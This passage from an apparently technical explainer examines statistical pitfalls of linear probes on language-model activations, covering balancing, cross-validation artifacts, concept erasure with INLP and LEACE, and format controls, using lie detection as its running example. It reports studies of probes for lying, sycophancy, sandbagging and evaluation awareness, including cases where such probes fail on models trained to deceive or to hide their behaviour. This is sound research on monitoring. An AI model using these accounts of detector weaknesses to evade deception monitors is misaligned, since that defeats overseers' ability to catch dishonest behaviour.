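The same thing can happen with the 1,000 answers. Suppose a probe's score is one point higher for a lie and one point lower under pressure:

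| Cell | Score | All answers | After subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, honest | 0 | 450 | 50 |
| Neutral, lie | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Pressure, honest | −1 | 100 | 50 |
| Pressure, lie | 0 | 400 | 50 |

Most lies and most honest answers score 0, so the probe can't tell them apart and its AUROC is only 0.64. Subsampling raises the AUROC to 0.88. It drops 800 answers, 750 of which scored 0, and keeps 200, 100 of which scored 0.

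Snoek and colleagues call the increase a bias and conclude that subsampling is not an appropriate control for a cue. They are right that 0.88 greatly overestimates how well the probe detects lies among the original answers. But within each prompt, this probe separates lies from honest answers perfectly. The original score was low because pressure masked the signal, and balancing reduced the masking. The dropped examples are harder even when the signal is real, so their difficulty can't show that the higher score is spurious. In another of their simulations, data with almost no true signal stayed at chance after balancing, so balancing didn't create a signal there.

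Balancing the brain scans is more worrying than balancing the table. Brain size is continuous, so there are no cells to sample from at random, and the remaining scans come disproportionately from men with small brains and women with large ones. Results for these people may not hold for others. When a cue has only two values, random subsampling within each cell keeps the cell's contents representative. The researcher should still test the finished probe on the dropped answers and report its score on the original mixture. Snoek and colleagues prefer to regress the cue out of the data, which is a form of erasure.

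### Perfectly balanced data and 0% accuracy

A balanced dataset can also produce a score far below chance. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give a very small example. A researcher compares two conditions, A and B, in four runs of a brain-imaging experiment. The conditions have no effect at all, but the measurement is always 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. To control for order, the researcher puts A first in two runs and B first in the other two:

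| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Condition B | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Both conditions average 15, so comparing their averages correctly shows no difference. Suppose the researcher instead uses cross-validation, which means training a classifier on three runs, testing it on the fourth, and repeating until every run has been the test run.

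When run 1 is the test run, the training values for A are 10, 20 and 20, which average 16.7, and the values for B are 20, 10 and 10, which average 13.3. The classifier learns that high values mean A. But in run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens when each of the other runs is the test run, so the accuracy is 0%.

Taking out run 1 removed one of the two runs in which A came first, so the training set contained more runs in the opposite order. The classifier therefore learned the reverse of the relationship in the test run. More data would make the effect smaller but wouldn't necessarily remove it.

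The remedy is to balance the cue within every training and test set. If the researcher holds out one run of each order, say runs 1 and 3, the training values are 10 and 20 for both conditions and accuracy is 50%. Choosing the order at random for each run works less well because, although accuracy averages 50%, a single experiment has a 3/8 chance of 0% accuracy, a 1/2 chance of 75% and a 1/8 chance of 100%.

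### Truth probes below 50%

The same mechanism can affect probes on language models. Marks and Tegmark's data include about 1,500 statements that a city is in a certain country, and the negation of each, so exactly one statement in each pair is true. In an informal experiment, someone shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, which should have destroyed any information about cities that they stored, and trained truth probes on a random 80% of the statements. Some probes were less than 50% accurate on the remaining 20%.

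Suppose "The city of Paris is in France" is in the training set and its negation is in the test set. Activations in the shuffled model still depend on the words, so the probe can learn that statements about Paris are true. It then wrongly labels the negation true. With a random split, about 80% of the test statements have their opposite in the training set. A probe that perfectly memorised the cities and learned nothing else would get all of those wrong and half of the others right, for an accuracy of 10%. Real probes memorise less perfectly, so the effect is smaller.

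This problem can arise even when the statements don't come in pairs. If a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones, the two left for testing are both false. Any feature that is exactly balanced in the whole dataset has this problem, because a surplus of true or false statements in the training set leaves too few of them in the test set.

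The remedy for paired statements is to put both members of each pair in the same set. Paris then appears once with each label, so the probe learns nothing from the name. A lie and an honest answer paired because they answer the same question should also stay together. If country names could also predict the label, all the statements about a country should go in the same set.

Holding out one example at a time causes a similar error even without a cue. Suppose a dataset has 100 lies and 100 honest answers, and a useless probe learns only how common lies are in its training data. When the test example is a lie, 99 of the 199 training examples are lies, so the probe gives it a score of 0.497. When the test example is honest, the score is 0.503. Every lie scores below every honest answer, so the AUROC is 0. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* proposes also removing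 one random example of the class opposite to the test example's from each training set, so that every training set has the same balance.

Görgen and colleagues recommend a check that would catch most of these errors, which is to run exactly the same analysis on the cue alone instead of the data. In their example, entering the trial number in place of the brain measurements gives 0%, which reveals the problem before any brain is scanned. For a lie detector, the researcher would replace the activations with a 0 for the neutral prompt and a 1 for pressure. The result should be 0.5, and a value clearly below or above that is a warning sign.

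### How far to go

It is fairly easy to tell whether data are balanced when there is only one cue. But real text contains thousands of possible cues, and Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing cannot deal with all of them.

They start from a proposal to balance every individual word, so that no word makes any label more likely. They use four training examples for judging sentiment to show that this is not enough. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the two-word phrases. If it learns that "very good" is always positive, it will misjudge "not very good". A researcher could balance pairs of words as well, but the problem would recur with longer phrases.

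At the other extreme, if every combination of words up to the length of the longest text is equally common with each label, a probe has nothing left to learn. In the exclusive-or example, the data are already balanced separately for the model's belief and for the word it says. Balancing the two jointly would require half of the model's answers to be honest when it believes "no" and says "yes", which contradicts the definition of a lie.

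Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable even if it were possible. People rely on defaults when they lack context. For example, they assume that someone who receives a gift is happy and that a question about the president concerns the current one. A dataset in which exceptions are as common as the default would prevent a model from learning the default.

A lie detector can lose a useful default in the same way. In the original 1,000 answers, 10% of the neutral answers and 80% of those under pressure are lies. If the activations contain no other sign of whether an answer is a lie, those rates are the best available estimates of the chance that it is. A probe trained on four equal cells would output 50% with or without pressure. Whether that matters depends on whether pressure is a contextual cue or a nuisance cue, a distinction missing from the argument about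 single words. If the default exists only because one team wrote all the lies, there is little reason to preserve it.

Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can improve generalisation by removing some misleading correlations, but they object to the goal of removing all of them. There is still a good case for balancing a few cues that the researcher has identified in advance, and the best evidence for this comes from image classifiers.

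### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied networks that had learned to rely on a cue. One of its datasets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds in front of land or water. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images. The two matching combinations of bird and background contain 3,498 and 1,057 images, and the two mismatched combinations contain 184 and 56. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations.

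| Training images in which the background matches | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, plain grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched images could recognise the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned both features, but its output depended too much on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore retrained only the network's last layer, using a small dataset in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. This matched or beat much more complicated methods on standard tests.

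Retraining the last layer on balanced data amounts to training a linear probe. In a harder test, each image had a simple digit in the top half and a more complex picture in the bottom half, and during training each digit always appeared with the same kind of picture. The networks relied entirely on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A probe trained on the same unbalanced data could also have relied on the digit alone. A linear probe trained on balanced data still identified the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but was less accurate when it showed a car or a truck.

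Later work tested how much balancing is necessary. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) balanced only the classes, which doesn't require background labels. Averaged over four datasets, class balancing achieved 94% of the performance of full balancing, compared with 76% when the classes were unbalanced too. Retraining seemed to help even when the new data had the same imbalance between combinations of class and background as the original data, though the reason was unknown.

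Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) largely resolved the puzzle in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. They varied the size of the small cells from 5% to 100% of the large ones, separately for the original training and the retraining. Retraining gave a significant improvement only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Some earlier studies that reported success had used better-balanced data without drawing attention to it, or had started from unusually poor networks. The experiments didn't support the explanation Hill and colleagues had first suspected, which involved the geometry of trained networks.

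They also found that equally sized cells aren't always best. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words like "not" are a cue for contradiction, worst-group accuracy fell as the cells approached equal size. This fits Schwartz and Stanovsky's view that a cue can be partly legitimate, because negation often does create a contradiction.

### Why discarding data can help the worst group

Throwing away most of a dataset can improve a classifier, even though more data normally reduce errors. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for classifiers that separate their training data. Such a classifier tends to put its boundary halfway between the closest examples of the two classes. A larger sample contains more extreme examples, so the larger class reaches further towards the smaller one and pushes the boundary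 in that direction.

Suppose each class has a single feature that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The example closest to the other class lies about 3.85 from its class average in a class of 10,000, and about 2.51 in a class of 100. The boundary, halfway between these two examples, therefore moves 0.67 towards the smaller class. If the averages are 8 apart, this raises the smaller class's error rate from about 3 to 43 in 100,000. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to the middle.

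Shifting the boundary doesn't affect AUROC. But Chaudhuri and colleagues show that when the classes are the same size and the cells within them are not, the classifier's weights can also change direction, which changes the ranking that AUROC measures. The effect depends on the distribution having tails. If the feature is spread evenly between fixed limits, the most extreme values in a large sample are barely further out than those in a small one, so discarding data makes no difference.

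### Describing a model or building a classifier

Most of this research aims to build a classifier that works for every group, so researchers can choose whatever balance gives the best worst-group accuracy. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, adjusting the weight of each training example to improve the result on a small labelled set. Their method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of one percentage point over the best earlier method that needed the same number of group labels.

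Someone who wants to know what a model represents can't choose the balance in this way, because each balance corresponds to a different population and so to a different question. If the researcher tries several balances and reports the best score, that score is partly a result of having tried several. Comparisons between layers or models are also meaningful only if the same balance is used for all of them. It is better to fix the balance before training any probes, and to choose it for what it holds constant.

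Success also means something different for each aim. For an engineer, the retrained Waterbirds classifier is a better classifier. For someone studying the original network, the result shows that information about the bird was available in the last layer, even though the network's output often followed the background. A balanced probe for lying could likewise score highly on a model whose behaviour depends mostly on the pressure.

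A balanced probe's failure is harder to interpret. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) observe that networks sometimes discard important properties before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by retraining on features from all layers. So if a balanced probe finds nothing at one layer, the model may still have computed the property earlier. The balanced dataset may also be too small, as it probably was when Rane and colleagues subsampled their scans.

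## Removing a cue from the activations and testing whether the model uses it

Restriction and balancing both depend on examples that may be scarce, such as honest answers under pressure. Erasure keeps every example and removes the cue from the activations instead. Researchers can also put the altered activations back into the model to test whether it still lies, which they can't do by balancing the data. Both uses of erasure are harder if pressure and lying usually occur together, because removing the pressure cue then tends to remove some of the information about lying.

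### How erasure works

Brain-imaging researchers often use confound regression, the method that Snoek and colleagues prefer to subsampling. The researcher predicts each activation from the cue with a straight line and subtracts the prediction. If h is the list of activations and c is the value of the cue, the result is

h′ = h − b (c − c̄)

where c̄ is the average of the cue and b = cov(h, c) / var(c) is the list of slopes. In the data used to fit the lines, no activation is then correlated with the cue. To treat a new answer in the same way, the researcher has to know whether its prompt applied pressure.

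Iterative null-space projection (INLP), from *Null It Out* (2020), doesn't need the value of the cue for new examples. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe with weights w to predict the cue.
2. Remove the part of the activations that lies along w, which gives h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until the probes do no better than guessing.

Each repetition of step 2 applies a projection, and the finished eraser is the product of these projections, P = Pₘ … P₁P₀. One projection is usually not enough, because several directions can each predict part of the cue. No fixed number of repetitions guarantees that INLP has removed the cue.

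Least-squares concept erasure, from *LEACE* (2023), needs only one step. It relies on a proof that a linear probe can't beat a constant guess if the average activations are the same for every value of the cue, and that it can beat one if they differ. This holds for any convex training loss, including the one for logistic regression. Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the activations and the cue. Many transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance:

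h′ = h − W⁺PW (h − h̄)

Here h̄ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, P picks out the direction that varies with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a cue with two values, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h − a (ĉ − c̄), with a = cov(h, ĉ) / var(ĉ)

where ĉ is the best linear prediction of the cue from the activations. LEACE is therefore confound regression with the predicted cue in place of the true one. If the eraser may use the true cue, the smallest change that removes the covariance is confound regression itself.

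*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) describes a simpler method, mean projection, which removes each activation's component along the difference between the two classes' average activations. A single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 steps of INLP, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### When the cue and the target are correlated

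Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, (y, c). The target y is +1 for a lie and −1 for an honest answer, and the cue c is +1 for pressure and −1 for the neutral prompt. Each number is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, but y and c agree 85% of the time, so their correlation is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. This is close to the earlier set of 1,000 answers, in which the cue and the target agreed in 850 cases.

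The average of y is 0.7 under pressure and −0.7 under the neutral prompt. LEACE makes these averages equal by subtracting 0.7c from the first number, which leaves y − 0.7c, and it sets the second number to zero. The variance of y − 0.7c is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, or 51% of the original variance of y.

The last two columns of the table show the error rate of a probe with its boundary at zero when the target coordinate also contains normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

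| Answer | Share | Target coordinate before | After LEACE | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie under pressure | 42.5% | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 27.4% |
| Lie, neutral prompt | 7.5% | 1 | 1.7 | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Honest under pressure | 7.5% | −1 | −1.7 | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Honest, neutral prompt | 42.5% | −1 | −0.3 | 2.3% | 27.4% |

Accuracy falls from 97.7% to 76.7%, although the original coordinate was related to pressure only because lies were more common under pressure. A lie detector built this way would be worst at detecting lies told under pressure, which make up 85% of all the lies.

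Within each prompt, the probe still ranks lies above honest answers as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.998. Across both prompts, the AUROC drops to 0.86 because LEACE shifts the two prompts' scores in opposite directions. Conditional probing avoids this problem because the probe receives the prompt as a separate input, so it can add the 0.7c back and lose nothing.

If the researcher first balances the data, y and c are uncorrelated, so LEACE removes the cue coordinate and leaves y unchanged. The researcher can also fit the eraser on balanced data and apply it to the original answers, which keeps the error rate at 2.3% in every cell. In the original population, however, y still predicts pressure with 85% accuracy. No eraser can prevent this without damaging the target, because knowing which answers are lies helps predict which prompts applied pressure.

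*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes two goals for erasure on these grounds. Global erasure makes the averages equal over the whole dataset, while task-conditional erasure makes them equal among examples with the same target value. In the two-number example, task-conditional erasure leaves y intact even without balancing. Similarly, some brain-imaging researchers fit the regression on only one class, such as the honest answers. Snoek and colleagues treat this as a different procedure because it doesn't separate the sources of information a classifier uses.

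A method called SPLINCE instead keeps the global constraint and also preserves the covariance between the activations and the target. In the example, it can do this only by roughly doubling y − 0.7c. The noise grows by the same factor, so the probe makes the same mistakes.

The cue can also remain detectable when the averages are equal. Without noise, the sign of y − 0.7c always matches the sign of y, so it predicts the prompt correctly 85% of the time. Used as a score for pressure, y − 0.7c has an AUROC of 0.72, yet a logistic regression trained to predict pressure from it would give it a weight of zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that the guarantee applies to the average loss, not to the rankings that AUROC measures. A researcher who reports AUROC for the target should therefore also report it for the supposedly erased cue.

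### Accuracy below chance, and what remains

Erasure can also make a probe score below chance. When Snoek and colleagues regressed brain size out of their whole dataset before cross-validation, this happened to gender classifiers in all the white-matter analyses and some of the grey-matter ones. In simulated data with no signal, accuracy fell further as the correlation between cue and target grew and as they added features, reaching 0% with a perfect correlation and 1,000 features.

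The cause is similar to that of the 0% accuracy in perfectly balanced data. Regressing the cue out of the features on the whole dataset leaves every feature with exactly zero correlation with the cue, and so almost none with a target that closely follows it. Any correlation in the training set therefore reverses in the test set.

The remedy is to calculate the slopes from the training data alone, separately for each fold of the cross-validation, and subtract the resulting predictions from both the training and the test data. With this change, the classifiers for gender scored above chance in every analysis, and accuracy on the simulated data without a signal stayed at 50%. Snoek and colleagues suggest that the error may explain why researchers in an earlier study could no longer decode task rules from brain scans after regressing out reaction time. LEACE also sets the covariance to exactly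 zero in the data used to fit it, so it too needs to be fitted on the training data alone.

Linear regression leaves behind any part of a cue that the activations encode nonlinearly. Suppose one activation is 0 under the neutral prompt and either +1 or −1, equally often, under pressure. Its average is 0 under both prompts, so confound regression and LEACE leave it unchanged, but its square identifies the prompt every time. Snoek and colleagues suggest nonlinear regression for such cases, but it removes only the relationships that the chosen regression can fit. *LEACE* includes a conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated.

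### When the cue's probe uses the target

Another weakness of INLP is that it assumes a probe trained to predict the cue will use only the features that encode the cue. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this assumption can fail even under favourable conditions. In their lemma, the activations store the cue and the target in separate coordinates, and the cue's coordinates alone can predict the cue perfectly. The probe maximises its margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. If the target's coordinates also predict the cue correctly for those examples, the probe will give those coordinates some weight because this widens the margin.

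For example, suppose the activations for pressure are (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and those for the neutral prompt are (−1, −1) and (1, −3), again with the target first and the cue second. The cue coordinate separates the prompts perfectly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both coordinates equally has a margin of √2 (about 1.41), so training that maximizes the margin selects it instead. Logistic regression reaches the same boundary if trained for long enough on separable data.

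INLP then removes the wrong direction. In this example, its first step turns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), which erases the target from the two points where cue and target agree. It turns (−1, 3) into (−2, 2), so the cue is still present in the other points. Kumar and colleagues show that later steps can't undo this mixing, and that further projection can eventually destroy all the information in the activations.

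They tested this on classifiers that didn't rely on the cue, which they obtained by restricting each classifier's training data to one value of the cue. A good eraser should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged. They ran 20 steps of INLP on data in which the cue and the task label agreed between 50% (no correlation) and 99% of the time.

| Dataset | Task | Cue | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
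| Synthetic-Text | Does the sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length | 50%, even without a correlation |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words | Chance, except without a correlation |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does the tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, except without a correlation |
| Twitter-AAE | Is the tweet positive or negative? | Author's race | Below 60%, except without a correlation |

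The stronger the correlation, the faster the task information disappeared. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. On Synthetic-Text with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at the seventh step. By then, INLP had made a classifier that originally ignored sentence length depend on it, and changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any erasure.

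Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network to do its task while preventing a second classifier from predicting the cue. This reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the two Twitter datasets. They point out that the second classifier's accuracy can't confirm that the cue was removed, because even if every feature of the cue were gone, the task features would still predict the cue as often as the task and cue labels agree.

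LEACE doesn't train a probe, so the lemma doesn't apply to it directly. LEACE can still damage a correlated target, as the two-number example shows, but the damage is limited to one direction when the cue has two values. In a test on short biographies, LEACE removed gender from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. The retrained classifier presumably used other features correlated with gender, so an audit should test the probe that will run on the erased activations.

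### Erasing a cue and watching the model

A probe can detect a cue more accurately in a model that relies on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often answer yes merely because the sentences share words. On examples where this cue was misleading, an ordinary model was right 38.9% of the time, and one trained to resist the cue was right 74.0% of the time. Yet a linear probe detected the cue with 93.0% accuracy in the resistant model, compared with 88.8% in the ordinary one. In general, the cue was easier to extract from the models that relied on it less.

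*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing directly whether a model uses a property by erasing it from the activations at one layer, letting the model finish its computation, and measuring how the output changes. If the output gets worse, the model was presumably using the property. Elazar and colleagues tested BERT this way, using INLP to erase properties, and found that how accurately an ordinary probe predicted a property wasn't correlated with how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

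Kumar and colleagues object that their classifiers lost accuracy after INLP even though they didn't use the cue, so amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that they did. Part of the problem is that INLP removes so many dimensions. When the LEACE researchers repeated the amnesic probing experiment on part-of-speech tags, 20 steps of INLP removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. Even after INLP, a probe could still predict the tags better than by guessing the most common one. INLP affected BERT's predictions most at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The choice of erasure method therefore changed the conclusion about where the model uses grammar.

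A common control is to remove random directions instead and check that the model's performance drops less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random removal reduced performance more than INLP did in two of three cases, so INLP's effect in those cases was not evidence that the model used the property. Mean projection and LEACE passed this control in all three cases. They also did better than INLP on a second control, which gives the model the correct value of the erased property and checks that its performance recovers.

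Erasure at one layer may miss information that the model can reconstruct from elsewhere, so *LEACE* also describes "concept scrubbing", which erases a property at every layer. Each eraser must be fitted on activations computed after the earlier erasers have been applied. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA-7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older one-step method raised it to 3.24 bits, worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency (2.90). Using only that method would have led the researchers to overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

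Even with better erasure, the test can mislead when the cue is correlated with the target. In the two-number example, suppose the model lies whenever the target coordinate, including the noise, is above zero, and never uses the cue coordinate. If a researcher fits LEACE on the unbalanced data and erases pressure, about a quarter of the model's lies under pressure disappear, so it looks as if the model had been using the cue. Erasing a random direction for comparison wouldn't expose the mistake, because one random direction among thousands of dimensions hardly affects the target. Fitting LEACE on balanced data would expose it, because the model's answers then stay the same.

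Reversing a cue instead of erasing it makes the error larger. *MidSteer* (2026) studies steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. It proves that steering to delete a concept is a special case of LEACE, and it describes a related transformation that reverses the covariance with the concept. The smallest change that reverses the covariance replaces y with y − 1.4c. For a lie under pressure, this moves the target coordinate y from 1 to −0.4, so a model that never used the cue would usually answer honestly.

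A negative result can also mislead. If pressure causes the model to decide at layer 10 to lie, erasing the information about pressure at layer 20 may have no effect, because the decision is already stored separately. The test shows only whether the later layers still depend on that information. Erasing it at several layers, one at a time, can help locate where the model stops depending on it.

### Changing the cue in the prompt

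Researchers can avoid the eraser by changing the cue in the input. Kumar and colleagues built the Synthetic-Text dataset to do this, because for most cues nobody knows how to change the cue without changing anything else in the text. It isn't clear, for example, which words in a tweet would differ if its author were of another gender. In Synthetic-Text, they could lengthen or shorten a sentence without affecting whether it contained a number word, and they measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed.

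Pressure is easier to change, because the researcher writes the prompt. If the 500 questions under each prompt are comparable, the 1,000 answers already show that the pressure prompt raised the rate of lying from 10% to 80%. This comparison is better evidence than erasure that the prompt affects lying, because it doesn't depend on finding the right direction in the activations. But it doesn't show which internal state is responsible, or whether the effect came from the pressure itself or some detail of the wording.

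### Predicting the activations from the cue

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction of probing. Their "encoding probe" predicts the activations from several known features at once, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measure the share of the variance in the activations that it fails to explain:

UV = 1 − R²

They then leave out one set of features, refit the regression and record how much UV rises. The increase measures what that set contributes beyond all the others.

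In the two-number example, the lie label and the pressure label together explain all the variance, so UV is 0. Without the pressure label, the regression still predicts y perfectly but explains only 0.7² = 49% of the variance of c, so UV rises to ½ × 0.51, or about 0.26. Leaving out the lie label instead also gives about 0.26, and leaving out both gives 1. Each label therefore accounts for about 26% of the variance by itself, and the remaining 49% could be attributed to either. On balanced data, each label accounts for 50% and none of the variance is ambiguous.

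This can give very different results from ordinary probes. In one speech model, Shen and colleagues' ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3%, but the speaker's identity contributed less to the activations than the sounds did. In a version fine-tuned to recognise speakers, ordinary probes still detected speech sounds in the top layers, but leaving the sounds out of the encoding probe made almost no difference there. The method also helps test whether probes for grammar only identify words. In BERT and two speech models, grammatical features explained some variance that the words didn't, although the words contributed more.

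Shen and colleagues stress that the encoding probe is observational. A feature can account for much of the variance without affecting the output, or account for little and still determine it. A feature's measured contribution also depends on how much detail the researcher uses to describe it, so a detailed description of the prompt would have an advantage over a yes/no label for lying.

### Testing a cue that conditioning has removed

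A researcher who has trained a lie detector only on answers given under pressure can't use those answers to find out what information the restriction discarded, because pressure never varies in them. Pressure has no covariance with the activations, so LEACE and confound regression would change nothing, and an encoding probe would attribute no variance to it. The researcher has to bring back the neutral answers or generate new ones. Balanced data don't have this limitation because they include both pressured and neutral answers.

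| Test | What a clear effect would show about pressure | What could produce the effect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the prompt | It changes how often the model lies | The wording of the prompts |
| Erasing pressure at one layer | Later layers use it when the model lies | Damage to the target or to other correlated features |
| Leaving pressure out of an encoding probe | It accounts for variance in the activations that lying doesn't | Another property of the prompt that isn't among the features |

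The results are more informative together than separately. Suppose swapping the prompt reduces lies from 80% to 10%, but erasing information about pressure at layer 20, with an eraser fitted on balanced data, leaves the rate at 80%. The model has then probably used the pressure before layer 20, and a probe at that layer may still detect the resulting decision to lie. In that case, the restriction would have discarded little that the detector needed. If erasure at layer 20 also reduces the lies, the later layers still depend on information about pressure that the restriction kept the detector from learning.

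## Removing cues from the prompt and the text

A researcher can edit the text that produces the activations instead of editing the activations themselves. If the conversation no longer contains an instruction to deceive, a probe can't respond to the instruction. Researchers usually delete the words that give the label away or rewrite every example in the same format. They also compare the probe with a classifier given only the text. When a probe's score falls after an edit, the probe was often relying on a shortcut, but the edit may also have removed what prompted the model to lie, or produced text unlike anything in the probe's training data.

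### Deleting the evidence

When researchers evaluate a monitor that reads a model's output, they normally hide any text that states the answer, such as a system prompt telling the model to fail a test. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026) applied the same rule to probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In the version presented at the ICML 2026 conference, filtering out such text, which could be in the system prompt or in the reasoning the model writes before its answer, lowered AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

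They also trained models to show a behaviour without stating it. On these models, the probes' AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text. For sandbagging it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, so the probes were barely better than guessing.

Filtering the text and training the model could each lower a probe's score for different reasons, and Cooney and colleagues also found that detectors did much worse on models trained to deceive. Because both comparisons point the same way, the probes probably depended on the text, though the text may also have been relevant to the model.

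A researcher can also filter in several ways, which don't test the same thing. Take the 500 answers that the model in the pressure example gave under pressure, 400 of them lies:

- **Ignore the activations at the pressure prompt.** The model still reads the whole conversation, so the probe may still detect the pressure at the answer.
- **Delete the prompt and paste in the original answers.** The pressure is gone, but most of the 400 lies are now statements that the model would not have made.
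- **Delete the prompt and let the model answer again.** If the model now lies as often as it does under the neutral prompt, only 50 of the 500 answers are lies, and the old labels no longer apply.

Ignoring the activations is the only method that preserves both the lie and its cause. The other methods remove the cue more thoroughly but also change what the model is doing. There is much less to delete if honest and dishonest answers already follow the same prompt.

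### Holding the format fixed

Researchers can give every example the same format, since they can't delete format from a text. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) did this for evaluation-awareness probes, which are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests that look very different. She used a language model to rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options, and added conversational prompts from a test of dialogue reasoning. She also matched the lengths of the original benchmark questions and user requests.

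The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as a test. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and user requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational prompt from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request | 0.0% | 0.0% |
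| User request rewritten as a benchmark question | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe clearly responds to the format. Writing style didn't have the same effect, since the probe flagged almost no user requests as tests after Devbunova had them rewritten in an academic tone. The rewriting also added a cue, because the rewriting model filled in answers to some of the questions. With those answers present, the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice questions. After Devbunova removed the answers, it flagged 94% to 95%.

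It is less clear that the standard probe was wrong. A multiple-choice question with four options is good evidence of a test, so the model may well represent it as one even if the request originally came from a user. The "deployment" label only records where the text came from. We would need to find out how the model itself classifies the rewritten requests to know whether 94.5% is an error rate.

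The paired probe's success is also doubtful. The conversational test prompts were the opening lines of dialogues, which contain little to suggest a test, yet the probe flagged all of them. It could have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, because all the deployment prompts came from one collection of user conversations and the test prompts came from four other datasets. It flagged none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, although researchers use those to test models too.

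With a single shared format, the result still depends on that format. The average cosine between Noël's probe directions was 0.37 for different wordings, compared with almost 1 for the same wording on different tasks. Using several formats and reporting the score for each is therefore safer. Noël also scored a direction he had constructed to contain no information about evaluation, and it reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. Those scores came from prompts that paired synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, so the difference in format was enough to produce that part of them.

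### When the control removes the label

A control for format can be so strict that no probe could pass it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. For each type, they took 250 questions from a different benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy.

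They then used confound regression to remove the effects of the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They concluded that the separation was entirely due to format.

But each type of reasoning came from a single source, so subtracting the effect of the source also subtracts the effect of the type. This subtraction leaves all three types with nearly the same average activations, as LEACE would, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and response length.

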